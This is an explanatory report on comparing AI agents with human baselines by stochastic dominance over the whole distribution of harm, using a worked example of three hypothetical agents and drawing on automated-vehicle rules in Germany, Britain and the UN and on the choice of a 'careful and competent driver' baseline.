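# Requiring AI agents to be no riskier than a human baseline across the whole distribution of harm

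## What it means to compare whole distributions of harm

Stochastic dominance ranks two uncertain prospects by their entire probability distributions instead of their averages. Forms of it go back to 1932, according to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, though researchers in fields from finance to agriculture began using it widely only around 1970. The same mathematics can compare an AI agent (software that drives a car or repairs code with little supervision) with the people who would otherwise do the work.

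Rules for AI agents often require them to be "at least as safe as a human", and people who apply these rules usually compare averages, such as injuries per million miles or errors per thousand cases. A stricter reading requires the agent to be no riskier than people across the whole distribution of harm, from small harms to catastrophes. How strict this is depends on whether the rule uses first-order or second-order dominance.

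### Three agents that beat the human average

Take a job in which harms come in four sizes, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, on a scale where a harm of size 10 is ten times as large as a harm of size 1. No task causes more than one harm, and most cause none. Over 100,000 tasks, people and three hypothetical agents have these records:

| | Size 1 | Size 10 | Size 100 | Size 1,000 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
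| Humans | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| Agent A | 400 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 13,200 |
| Agent B | 600 | 300 | 30 | 0 | 6,600 |
| Agent C | 100 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 15,300 |

All three agents do less harm per task than people do. The maker of agent C could truthfully advertise 89% fewer incidents and 10% less total harm. But agent C also causes fifteen catastrophes where people cause ten, and those fifteen tasks account for 98% of its total harm. Agent B causes more harms of size 10 than people do, but no catastrophes.

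The average gives no hint of any of this, because it multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the products. As TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains to engineering students, an expected value cannot distinguish a risk made up of many small harms from one made up of a few large ones. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected for the same reason to the slogan that risk is probability times consequence, since it puts a rare disaster on a par with a frequent nuisance. The risk, they argued, is the whole curve and not its mean. (They went on to say that even one curve is too little, because analysts are unsure where the curve lies. That uncertainty is the business of statistical testing.)

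Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have since applied the complaint to the training of language models in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They criticise an established safety method for capping only the expected harm from a model's answers, with no separate limit on rare, severe harms such as leaks of private data.

### The exceedance curve and first-order dominance

Write X for the harm that one task causes when the agent does it, and Y for the harm when a human does it. No harm counts as zero, and worse harm is a larger number. The exceedance curve of X gives, for each harm level h, the probability P(X ≥ h) that a task causes harm of at least h. Kaplan and Garrick built such curves by sorting outcomes by severity and adding up the probabilities from the worst one down. For the humans in the example, the sum starts with the 10 harms of size 1,000, rises to 50 with the harms of size 100,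 and so on:

| Tasks per 100,000 with harm of at least | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1,250 | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| Agent A | 510 | 110 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent B | 930 | 330 | 30 | 0 |
| Agent C | 135 | 35 | 15 | 15 |

Safety engineers already use curves of this kind. The most widely used, according to TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, is the FN curve, which plots the probability of exceeding each number of deaths, often on logarithmic axes.

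An agent has first-order dominance over people when its exceedance curve is nowhere above theirs:

P(X ≥ h) ≤ P(Y ≥ h) for every h.

Baringhaus and Grübel (2009), in *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order*, state the condition with the probability of exceeding h, not of reaching it, which makes no difference once the condition covers every level. Another equivalent form uses quantiles. The quantile Q_X(p) is the smallest harm level that at least a fraction p of tasks do not exceed:

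Q_X(p) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ p }.

First-order dominance means Q_X(p) ≤ Q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1. At p = 99.99%, the human quantile is 100 and agent C's is 1,000, so agent C fails the test.

Agent A passes because its count is below the human count at three levels of harm and equal at the highest, and an agent only has to be no riskier than people. Agent B fails at one level, where 330 of its tasks cause harm of at least 10, compared with 250 for people. Agent C fails at the 1,000 level.

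An agent that fails the test is not necessarily worse than people. The human curve is above agent C's at three levels out of four, so people do not dominate agent C either. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Betting on Bets* that first-order dominance is only a partial order, because neither distribution dominates the other when their curves cross. Baringhaus and Grübel note that two distributions with the same mean are comparable under this order only if they are identical, and they consider it too restrictive for comparing risks.

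The reward for so strict a condition is agreement among people who weigh harms differently. Suppose an evaluator assigns a harm of size h the weight w(h), with w(0) = 0, and write N(h) for the exceedance count at level h. The evaluator's total for an agent is

w(1)·N(1) + [w(10) − w(1)]·N(10) + [w(100) − w(10)]·N(100) + [w(1,000) − w(100)]·N(1,000).

If the evaluator thinks that more harm is never better, w(1) and every bracket are zero or positive. An agent whose counts are no higher than the human ones at any level then gets a total no higher than the human total, whatever the weights. But if the agent's count is higher at even one level, an evaluator who cares only whether harm reaches that level will prefer the human. First-order dominance therefore holds exactly when every evaluator who thinks that more harm is never better accepts the agent, as they all do with agent A. Arnold and colleagues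 give the general form of this result, for all increasing utility functions.

### Expected excess and second-order dominance

An evaluator can object to agent B only from an odd position. One who cares only about whether harm reaches 10 would count 330 bad tasks against 250, but would also treat a harm of 10 and a harm of 1,000 as equally bad. Second-order dominance excludes such views.

The definition rests on the expected excess, the average amount by which harm exceeds a threshold t, counting zero when it does not:

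E[(X − t)⁺], where (X − t)⁺ is the larger of X − t and 0.

Insurers have a use for this number. A stop-loss contract pays whatever part of a loss lies above t, and Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, identifies the expected excess with the pure premium of that contract, its price before any margin. An agent has second-order dominance over people when

E[(X − t)⁺] ≤ E[(Y − t)⁺] for every t.

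Mathematicians call this relation the increasing convex order, and actuaries call it the stop-loss order. For the running example the expected excess per 100,000 tasks is:

| Threshold t | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 17,000 | 15,750 | 13,500 | 9,000 |
| Agent A | 13,200 | 12,690 | 11,700 | 9,000 |
| Agent B | 6,600 | 5,670 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Agent C | 15,300 | 15,165 | 14,850 | 13,500 |

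At t = 10, the human figure is 13,500, because forty harms of size 100 exceed the threshold by 90 each (3,600 in total) and ten harms of size 1,000 exceed it by 990 each (9,900 in total). The expected excess falls in a straight line between neighbouring harm sizes and is zero for everyone from 1,000 upward, so checking these four thresholds is enough to compare the agents with humans at every threshold. Agents A and B pass. Agent C fails because its expected excess, though below the human figure at first, is above it between thresholds of about 3.7 and 1,000.

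Second-order dominance also corresponds to a class of evaluators. It holds exactly when E[f(X)] ≤ E[f(Y)] for every weighting f that is nondecreasing and convex. Convexity means that each further unit of harm counts for at least as much as the unit before it, so one harm of size 1,000 is at least as bad as ten harms of size 100. These evaluators dislike both harm and its concentration in large events, though the borderline member of the class, who simply adds up harm, is indifferent to concentration. The threshold condition covers all of them because each function (x − t)⁺ is nondecreasing and convex, and sums of such functions can reproduce or approximate any weighting in the class. All of these evaluators accept agent B, but one who counts only the part of each harm above 100 rejects agent C, which scores 13,500 against the human baseline's 9,000.

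Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that when two prospects have the same average, the ordering has three equivalent descriptions: every risk-averse person likes the riskier prospect no better than the safer one, the riskier prospect results from shifting probability out of the centre of the safer one into both tails, and the riskier prospect has the same distribution as the safer one plus noise that averages zero. In the running example, replacing eleven harms of size 100 with one of size 1,000 and ten of size 10 keeps the number of incidents at eleven and the total harm at 1,100, but makes the record riskier in the second-order sense. Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that ranking prospects by variance gives a different order, so a rule that limits the mean and variance of harm cannot replace the second-order comparison.

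### Conditional value at risk

Risk managers often prefer to speak of the worst cases. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level p is the average harm in the worst fraction 1 − p of tasks. Bello, Mulero and colleagues (2024), in *On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk*, write it as the average of the quantiles above p:

CVaR_p(X) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ Q_X(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

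A common shortcut goes wrong on data like these. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, computed CVaR as the average loss given that the loss reaches the quantile, and they assumed for simplicity that the distribution has no jumps. A scale with four harm sizes is nothing but jumps. Consider the worst 20 human tasks in 100,000. The quantile is 100, and the fifty tasks that cause at least that much harm average 280. The worst twenty, however, are ten harms of size 1,000 and ten of size 100, and their average is 550. The later paper *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete cases, and Rockafellar, in *The Convex Analysis of Random Variables*, gives a formula that works for both kinds of distribution:

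CVaR_p(X) = the minimum over c of { c + E[(X − c)⁺] / (1 − p) }.

This formula links CVaR to second-order dominance. If the agent's expected excess is no greater than the human one at every threshold, then the expression in braces is no greater for every c, so its minimum, the CVaR, is no greater either. Conversely, E[(X − t)⁺] is the largest value of (1 − p)·(CVaR_p(X) − t) as p varies from 0 to 1, so if the agent's CVaR is no higher at every level, its expected excess is no higher at every threshold. Second-order dominance is therefore equivalent to having a CVaR no higher at every level, as both Guéant and Bello et al. note.

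The words "at every level" carry a lot of weight, as the average harm in the worst tasks shows:

| Worst tasks per 100,000 | 1,000 (level 99%) | 250 (99.75%) | 50 (99.95%) | 10 (99.99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 16.75 | 64 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Agent A | 13.2 | 51.8 | 244 | 1,000 |
| Agent B | 6.6 | 20.8 | 64 | 100 |
| Agent C | 15.3 | 61.2 | 304 | 1,000 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev give 90%, 95% and 99% as the levels in common use, and agent C has a lower CVaR than people at all three. Its incidents are so rare that the worst 1% of its tasks includes all of them, so its CVaR at 99% is its mean harm multiplied by a hundred. Raising the level to 99.99% does not reveal the problem either, because the worst ten tasks are catastrophes for both agent C and people. Agent C has a higher CVaR than people only at levels between about 99.82% and 99.99%. Bello and colleagues warn that a comparison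 at one level is not very informative and can flip when the level changes. A drafter who wants to limit catastrophes with a single CVaR figure would need to know in advance at which levels the agent does worse.

### How the conditions nest

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance because the expected excess is an area under the exceedance curve:

E[(X − t)⁺] = ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from t upward.

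If the agent's curve is nowhere higher than the human baseline's, the area under it to the right of any threshold is no larger, so first-order dominance implies second-order dominance. Second-order dominance implies that the agent's mean harm is no higher, because harm is never negative and the expected excess over t = 0 is therefore the mean.

An agent can satisfy second-order dominance without satisfying first-order dominance, as Agent B does. It has 80 more tasks than the human baseline at level 10, which adds 80 × 9 = 720 to the area between 1 and 10, but it has fewer at levels 100 and 1,000, which removes 10,800 from the area above 10. Agent C has a lower mean than the baseline but fails second-order dominance, so a lower mean does not guarantee it.

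A single crossing of the two exceedance curves is often enough to recognise second-order dominance. Baringhaus and Grübel compare a Weibull distribution with mean 0.89 and an exponential distribution with mean 1. The Weibull curve is higher for outcomes below 1 and lower for outcomes above 1, so neither distribution has first-order dominance. The Weibull distribution does have second-order dominance by a standard criterion, because its mean is no higher and its curve crosses the other once, from above to below. An agent that has fewer severe accidents than a human but more minor ones would have this profile, provided the minor accidents do not push its average harm above the human average.

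Second-order dominance also requires average harm to be no higher than the baseline's, which is easy to forget because it sounds like a rule about tails. Bello and colleagues give a pair of Pareto distributions, a family with heavy tails, in which one has the lower CVaR at every level above about 55% but fails because its mean is 3.5, against 3 for the other. Similarly, an agent that does less harm than people in the worst 45% or so of cases, and in every smaller group of worst cases, can still break a second-order rule by doing more harm on average.

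### Gains, harms and the direction of the inequality

These definitions are often reversed elsewhere, since economists usually rank things people want more of. Arnold and colleagues define dominance for gains, as do Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, which compares models on scores where larger is better. In their convention, the dominant prospect is more likely to produce large values, and second-order dominance reflects the preferences of evaluators with increasing *concave* utility. Chittepu and colleagues keep the gains definition but apply it to costs, so the reference model dominates their safer model. Even specialists can get the direction wrong, as Rockafellar does when he presents gains and costs side by side and prints the second-order inequality for gains backwards.

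For harms, this report uses "the agent dominates" to mean that the agent is no riskier than the human baseline, so the agent's figure in every inequality is less than or equal to the human one.

For first-order dominance, converting a rule for gains into one for harms only requires reversing the inequality. For second-order dominance, that gives the wrong rule. The gains formula in Nitsure and colleagues accumulates the probabilities P(X ≤ x) from the bottom of the scale upward. A drafter who puts harms into that formula and reverses the inequality is comparing E[min(X, t)], the average harm after capping every harm at t. This gives additional harm less weight as harms grow larger. At t = 10, the capped harms per 100,000 tasks total 3,500 for people, 3,900 for agent B and 450 for agent C, and agent C's total is below people's at every other threshold too. The mistaken rule would therefore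 approve agent C, which causes fifteen catastrophes, and reject agent B, which causes none. The safe course is to convert harms to gains first, by replacing X with −X, or to use the expected excess from the start.

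## Deciding what the rule demands

Driving has the most developed rules for comparing machines with people, so drafters will probably start from their wording. Four are worth reading closely: a German ethics commission's 2017 principle, a 2024 British Act, a United Nations regulation that governments can still block, and a proposal from the road-safety group Families for Safe Streets. None of them requires dominance over severities, and anyone who borrows from them still has to choose an ordering.

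### Four rules and the orderings they imply

The German commission's second rule allows automated vehicles to be licensed only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Koopman and Widen (2024) quote the rule in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* and report that the German car industry in particular has followed it ever since. Under a balance of risks, a large fall in injuries can offset a small rise in deaths. The rule is most naturally read as comparing average harm, a test that agents A, B and C from the running example all pass. The German wording is stricter than first-order dominance in one small respect, because a system with exactly the human harm distribution satisfies dominance but does not reduce harm.

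Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has two aims, neither of which mentions the severity of harm. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim concerns harm per unit of driving, while the second concerns total harm, which also depends on how much people travel and how they would otherwise have travelled. Self-driving taxis could therefore meet the first aim but fail the second if they drew passengers away from buses.

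The Act requires the transport secretary to prepare safety principles with both aims in mind. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, sets the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers (deciding who these are is part of choosing the baseline). It then lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and staying within design limits. The department reasons that if vehicles behave as careful and competent drivers do, they will collectively be as safe. This predicts the distribution of harm without limiting it. Principle 6, under which makers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", is closer to a limit. But it concerns who bears the risk, not how severe the harm is, and "disproportionate" allows some increase.

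The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It argued that early British deployments will be too small and too local to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Safety varies between types of road, local data are patchy, and some police forces have had trouble collecting them. Collision figures also come too late, because the minister must decide on a vehicle before it has a record.

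These points count even more against a dominance rule, which also needs a reliable comparison at the rarest severities, and Koopman and Widen put the British death rate at only one per 192 million miles. But the points are objections to making a number the condition of authorisation. The Act also requires the minister to assess the whole fleet's safety every year, and that assessment will need an ordering of some kind. A count of people killed or seriously injured is the obvious candidate, but it would be a poor one. Suppose that harms of size 10 and above are the serious ones and that the assessors count incidents. Agent B then looks worse than people, with 330 serious incidents against 250, and agent C looks best, with 35, despite its fifteen catastrophes. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final principles may differ from the draft, although *Response to the Consultation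 on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft.

The UN regulation has nearly the same standard. In the draft that the department quotes, an automated driving system must, "as a general concept", be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. A parallel text for countries outside that treaty, including the United States and China, is only a template, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

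The phrase "general concept" matters because it leaves the method of comparison open. Under the proposed guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, and no single approach counts as better than another. One manufacturer could offer evidence of second-order dominance and another a comparison of averages, and both would comply with the rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. In comments to the American road-safety regulator on the template version, Consumer Reports (2026) objected that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for judging that comparison.

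Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* comes closest to dominance. Its "Gain & Guard Rule" requires vehicles to cut fatality, injury and crash rates at least tenfold before full commercial deployment, on an exposure-weighted average across all their authorised operating domains. They must also not raise any of these rates in any single domain. The three rates correspond roughly to three points on the exceedance curve. Because the second requirement doesn't let a fall in one rate offset a rise in another, it resembles a test of first-order dominance at those points within each domain.

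It has no level above a death, however, so much depends on how regulators count. In this example, a crash without injury is a harm of size 1, an injury is 10, one death is 100 and ten deaths are 1,000. Agent C has 15 fatal crashes to the human drivers' 50, which is a large improvement if regulators count fatal crashes, but it is worse than the human drivers if they count people killed, with 150 deaths to 140. All three agents fail the tenfold part, since even agent C cuts crashes only about ninefold.

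### Choosing how strict to be

The main options give these verdicts on the three agents:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm no higher | passes | passes | passes |
| CVaR no higher at 99% | passes | passes | passes |
| CVaR no higher at 99.95% | passes | passes | fails |
| Second-order dominance | passes | passes | fails |
| Almost first-order dominance, 10% violation | passes | passes | fails |
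| First-order dominance | passes | fails | fails |

A mean-only rule is easy to explain and needs the least data, but agent C passes it. A rule that uses a single CVaR level rejects C only if the drafter happens to pick the right level, whereas second-order dominance doesn't require picking one.

Almost dominance is a compromise that Leshno and Levy proposed in 2002, in a paper on prospects that "most" decision makers prefer, as opposed to all of them. They noticed that a tiny violation can defeat first-order dominance even where hardly anyone would hesitate over the choice. Their remedy is to measure the violation. For harms, let V be the area between the two exceedance curves where the agent's is higher, and T the whole area between them:

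V = ∫ (P(X > h) − P(Y > h))⁺ dh and T = ∫ |P(X > h) − P(Y > h)| dh, where h runs from 0 to infinity.

The agent has almost first-order dominance if V ≤ ε·T, where ε is a permitted fraction below one half. On the running example, the agent's area minus the human area, per 100,000 tasks, is:

| Part of the harm scale | 0 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | −320 | +720 | −1,800 | −9,000 |
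| Agent C | −1,115 | −1,935 | −3,150 | +4,500 |

Agent B's violation is 720 out of a total area of 11,840, or 6%. Agent C's is 4,500 out of 10,700, or 42%. With ε at 10%, B passes and C fails. At ε = 0 the rule is first-order dominance again. As ε approaches one half, the rule turns into a comparison of means, so C would pass with ε at 45%.

Almost dominance holds when the agent satisfies every evaluator whose weight for one more unit of harm varies across the scale by a factor of at most 1/ε − 1, which is 9 for ε = 10%. Agent B's savings are 15.4 times its violation, so only an evaluator who weighs harm between 1 and 10 more than 15.4 times as heavily as harm elsewhere could object to it. For agent C the ratio is 1.4, so an evaluator who thinks a unit of harm in the catastrophic range is about 40% worse than a unit elsewhere would reject it.

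Almost dominance does not control the level of harm at which a violation occurs. If agent C's makers reduced its catastrophes from fifteen to eleven and changed nothing else, its violation would drop to 12%. A rule with ε at 15% would approve the agent, although it would still cause more catastrophes than people do. A drafter who uses almost dominance should therefore allow violations only below a stated level of harm.

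Every option except first-order dominance also depends on the numbers assigned to harms. Suppose the assessors score the four sizes of harm 1, 2, 3 and 4, as a hospital's or security team's severity scale might. Agent C's violation is now 0.4% and agent B's is 19%, so the almost-dominance rule with ε at 10% reverses both verdicts. Agent B also fails second-order dominance, because its expected excess over a score of 1 is 360, against 310 for people. The first-order verdicts stay the same, because they depend only on the order of the harms. This is the best argument for first-order dominance, and it is strong where nobody can agree how many injuries are as bad as a death.

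When the numbers are agreed, the better general choice is second-order dominance combined with first-order dominance from size 100 upward (a form of restricted dominance). On its own, second-order dominance permits more deaths in single-death incidents if harm from disasters falls enough. It would also pass an agent that matched people on harms of size 1 and 10, had no catastrophes and caused sixty harms of size 100, even though people cause only fifty harms of size 100 or more. Adding the first-order requirement excludes that agent and still permits agent B.

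### When neither side dominates

Dominance rules are partial orders, so they leave some pairs unranked, and comparing people with machines is likely to produce many such pairs. Exceedance curves cross when two drivers or two programmers fail in different ways, and the Department for Transport expects automated vehicles to bring different risks. Second-order dominance ranks more pairs than first-order dominance, but it leaves agent C and the human baseline unranked because C has the lower mean and the higher expected excess at larger thresholds. Every dominance rule therefore needs a default for the pairs it leaves unranked.

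Most drafters will set a default for unranked agents without noticing. The rule "The agent must be no riskier at any level of harm" excludes all of them and leaves the work to people. This default favours whoever already has the job, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. If agent B were doing the work and people applied to replace it, a first-order rule would exclude them too, because they cause more harms at three of the four levels.

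There is a reason for some asymmetry. Koopman and Widen point out that when every vehicle has the same computer driver, one bad update can cause a cluster of severe crashes that human drivers are unlikely to match, and this risk may not show up in past records. Caution about a new agent makes sense when its worst failures are the least known part of its record. It makes less sense for agent B, which is worse than the human baseline only for harms of at least 10 and better at higher thresholds.

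A more useful default would refuse an agent whose curve is higher at severe levels and refer one whose curve is higher only at lesser levels to a named official, who would have to publish reasons for accepting or rejecting the trade-off. For agent B, the official would decide whether ten fewer catastrophes and twenty fewer tasks with harm of at least 100 justify eighty more tasks with harm of at least 10. People who weigh harms differently could argue about that trade-off, which they could not do if the rule had reduced everything to a mean.

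### The cost of refusing and delaying

If agent B is refused, the people who do its tasks cause 10,400 more units of harm per 100,000 tasks than it would. Kalra and Groves made the general case against such delays in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report. They modelled American road deaths if automated vehicles were deployed once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and compared this with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all the futures they considered. Koopman and Widen summarise the argument as a duty to deploy sooner once there is any measurable fall in deaths.

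This objection applies directly to the Families for Safe Streets rule, since a tenfold reduction is the 90% improvement that Kalra and Groves thought it a mistake to wait for. It applies less to dominance, which does not require near-perfection, because an agent that merely matched the human harm distribution would pass every rule in the table above. Dominance can still cause delay by refusing agents like B and by requiring proof about rare harms that takes a long time to gather. Counting deaths also assumes that ten deaths in one crash are no worse than ten separate ones, a question that dominance leaves open. Anyone who accepts that assumption will regret losing agent C, at 1,700 units of harm per 100,000 tasks, but for others, having five fewer catastrophes may justify refusing it.

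Koopman and Widen add that early deployment may put today's road users at greater risk to benefit future ones, which they call ethically controversial. They cite a 2018 testing death that happened much sooner than expected from human fatality rates. This criticism doesn't apply to the RAND argument if the vehicles really are 10% safer from the start, but nobody can know whether that holds for deaths until the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

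A rule about harm per task also leaves out the tasks' benefits and how many tasks are done. A driverless car might give a blind passenger independence, which an exceedance curve doesn't measure. Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheaper travel may increase the number of miles driven and so raise total deaths even if each mile is somewhat safer. Agent A does 22% less harm per task than people do, but total harm would still rise if its low price increased the number of tasks by more than 29%. Since its rate of catastrophes equals the human one, any increase in tasks would bring more catastrophes. Benefits and volume therefore need their own provisions. Dominance can serve as a condition that every candidate must meet before a regulator weighs its benefits and volume.

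### Whether parity is enough

Many people want machines to be safer than the humans they replace. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. Some respondents to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence, which preceded its draft of the British principles, complained that matching careful and competent human drivers was too unambitious. The department replied in its 2026 consultation paper that such drivers are already better than average, that a higher standard would delay the benefits, and that industry respondents knew of no way to define one measurably.

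That last reply is weaker than it looks, provided that regulators can measure the baseline at all. A dominance rule can include a safety factor k:

P(X ≥ h) ≤ P(Y ≥ h) / k for every h.

With k = 2, the agent must cause harm at or above any given size at most half as often as people do. Agent A fails because it causes as many catastrophes as people do, which a rule based on total harm would not reveal. The factor k can also be applied to the expected excess. Agent B meets this second-order rule with k = 2.5, because the tightest constraint is on total harm, and people's total harm is about 2.6 times Agent B's.

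The factor can vary with the severity of harm. A drafter worried about disasters could set it at 1 for minor harms and 5 for catastrophes, which would raise the standard where people care most. Koopman and Widen note that a factor of ten or more would let analysts ignore small mismatches between the human and machine data, but would also demand much more than a credible claim of parity needs. How strict to be about the level of risk is a separate choice from how strict to be about the shape of the distribution, and a phrase like "ten times safer" specifies only the level.

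### Why a positive risk balance is not sufficient

Koopman and Widen accept that a positive risk balance is necessary but argue that it is not enough to make the outcome acceptable to the public. They imagine vehicles that halve road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses, and others that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause every remaining one by rolling through a stop sign. Koopman later extended the first example to a world where automation cuts annual American road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, killed by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He expects the public to reject that world despite the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks they would have good reason to.

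These cases are not arguments for dominance, because dominance over severity would not prevent the trades they describe. It prevents a trade of many small harms for a few large ones, but not a trade of adult deaths for children's deaths, or of accidents for lawbreaking. In Koopman's example, every victim dies, so the harms are equally severe. If injuries and minor crashes fell in proportion and disasters did not increase, the automated fleet's exceedance curve would be lower than the human one at every level, and the fleet would pass even a first-order rule. To prevent these trades, the rule needs separate comparisons for each group of victims and limits on conduct such as running red lights.

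Koopman proposes treating safety as a list of constraints, all of which a vehicle must meet. He borrows the idea from Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which replaces the search for the best option with a set of thresholds for an acceptable one. A positive risk balance stays on the list, alongside defensive driving, respect for road rules and no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group. Dominance fits easily on this list and could replace the risk balance, because it also consists of constraints, one for each level of harm, and good performance at one level cannot make up for poor performance at another. However, each added constraint gives a beneficial system another way to fail. Koopman allows for this by requiring reasonable performance instead of perfection.

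Koopman and Widen give an example of a problem that no choice of ordering would fix. A carmaker fits automatic emergency braking to every automated vehicle, and net deaths are 10% lower than in the general fleet, where many older cars lack it. The braking accounts for the whole improvement, and the car is more dangerous when the computer drives it than when a person does. They call this a "risk subsidy". A first-order rule could approve such a vehicle as easily as a mean-only rule, because the error is in comparing it with people driving worse cars.

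## Choosing the human baseline

The emergency-braking example shows how a poorly chosen comparison group can make a strict rule ineffective. A human baseline always combines different people working in different conditions, so which agents pass depends on which people and conditions are included.

Suppose that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one serious crash per million miles, while risky drivers cover the rest and have eleven. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. A system with 1.5 serious crashes per million miles has 25% fewer than the average but 50% more than the careful drivers. It beats the average only where risky drivers cover more than 5% of the miles. In a town where they cover 20%, the average is 3, so even a system with 2.9 would beat it.

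Whole harm distributions mix in the same way. If group i does a share πᵢ of the activity, the baseline's exceedance curve is

P(Y ≥ h) = Σ πᵢ · P(Yᵢ ≥ h),

and its expected excess is the same weighted average of the groups' figures. The shares are shares of miles or tasks, not of people. An agent that dominates every group therefore dominates the mixture, but an agent can dominate the mixture and still be riskier than most of the people in it.

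Suppose that in the running example careful people do 80% of the tasks:

| Tasks per 100,000 with harm of at least | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 825 | 125 | 25 | 5 |
| Other people | 2,950 | 750 | 150 | 30 |
| All humans | 1,250 | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| Agent A | 510 | 110 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent B | 930 | 330 | 30 | 0 |

Agent A passed every rule when the baseline was all humans, so the choice of ordering didn't affect its result. When the baseline is careful people, it fails even a comparison of means, because it causes 13,200 units of harm and they cause 8,700. Agent B still has second-order dominance over careful people, but it fails once the rule also requires first-order dominance for harms of 100 units or more, because 30 of its tasks cause that much harm, compared with 25 of theirs.

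### The average driver, the faultless driver and the careful one

In their joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission described three possible safety baselines for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver who does not cause a fault accident. The other 38 modified these options or proposed something else. The Commissions concluded that the choice was political and that a minister should publish a measurable standard.

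The average is the easiest of the three to measure, and several developers told the Law Commissions that a higher initial standard would delay the benefits. But the average includes people who drive drunk, drowsy or disqualified. Their crashes raise the human curve, which allows the agent more risk. The Commissions pointed out that society prosecutes such drivers, whereas under a low standard similar collisions by machines would count as an acceptable part of the enterprise.

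Supporters of the faultless driver thought fault would be easier to quantify than care. But the robotaxi company Waymo (2020) observed that some methods built around avoiding blame do not fully address whether a vehicle takes reasonable action when another road user behaves unreasonably. Under a fault-based standard, a vehicle that made no effort to brake for drivers running red lights could have a clean record despite being in many harmful crashes.

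Careful and competent driving is already the legal standard for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), and the British Act applies it to automated vehicles. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a review of simulated driver models, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as skill in critical situations. It adds that a reference driver can be too careful, because a vehicle held to that standard might drive too cautiously to be useful.

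The British draft principles come closer to defining the group. The tenth principle is that comparisons should use data representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places and circumstances. This could mean all driving by people who are usually careful, or only driving done carefully. Careful people sometimes look away or misjudge a gap, and these lapses probably cause much of the harm they do. Excluding the lapses makes the baseline stricter, so a drafter should say which baseline the rule means.

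### What the public takes "careful and competent" to mean

For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), consultants held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They discussed road casualties, questioned an expert on automated vehicles, sorted scenarios and types of evidence, and completed surveys before and after the sessions.

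Beforehand, 37.9% of 87 respondents considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards, 72.6% of 84 did, and the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. The consultants did not recruit a representative sample or use a comparison group. They also showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average, and found that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The increase therefore partly reflects support for a definition that the organisers supplied.

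Without guidance, participants disagreed widely about who counts as a careful and competent driver. Some in Stirling wanted a standard equal to or better than the top 5% of drivers, while another participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent. Most participants in the driver groups thought the majority of British drivers met the description, but nobody in Leicester's non-driver group thought so. The consultants recommended telling the public that the standard matches only the very best drivers. That is a much smaller group than the sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers described in the draft principles, so the government's documents now support two different baselines under the same name.

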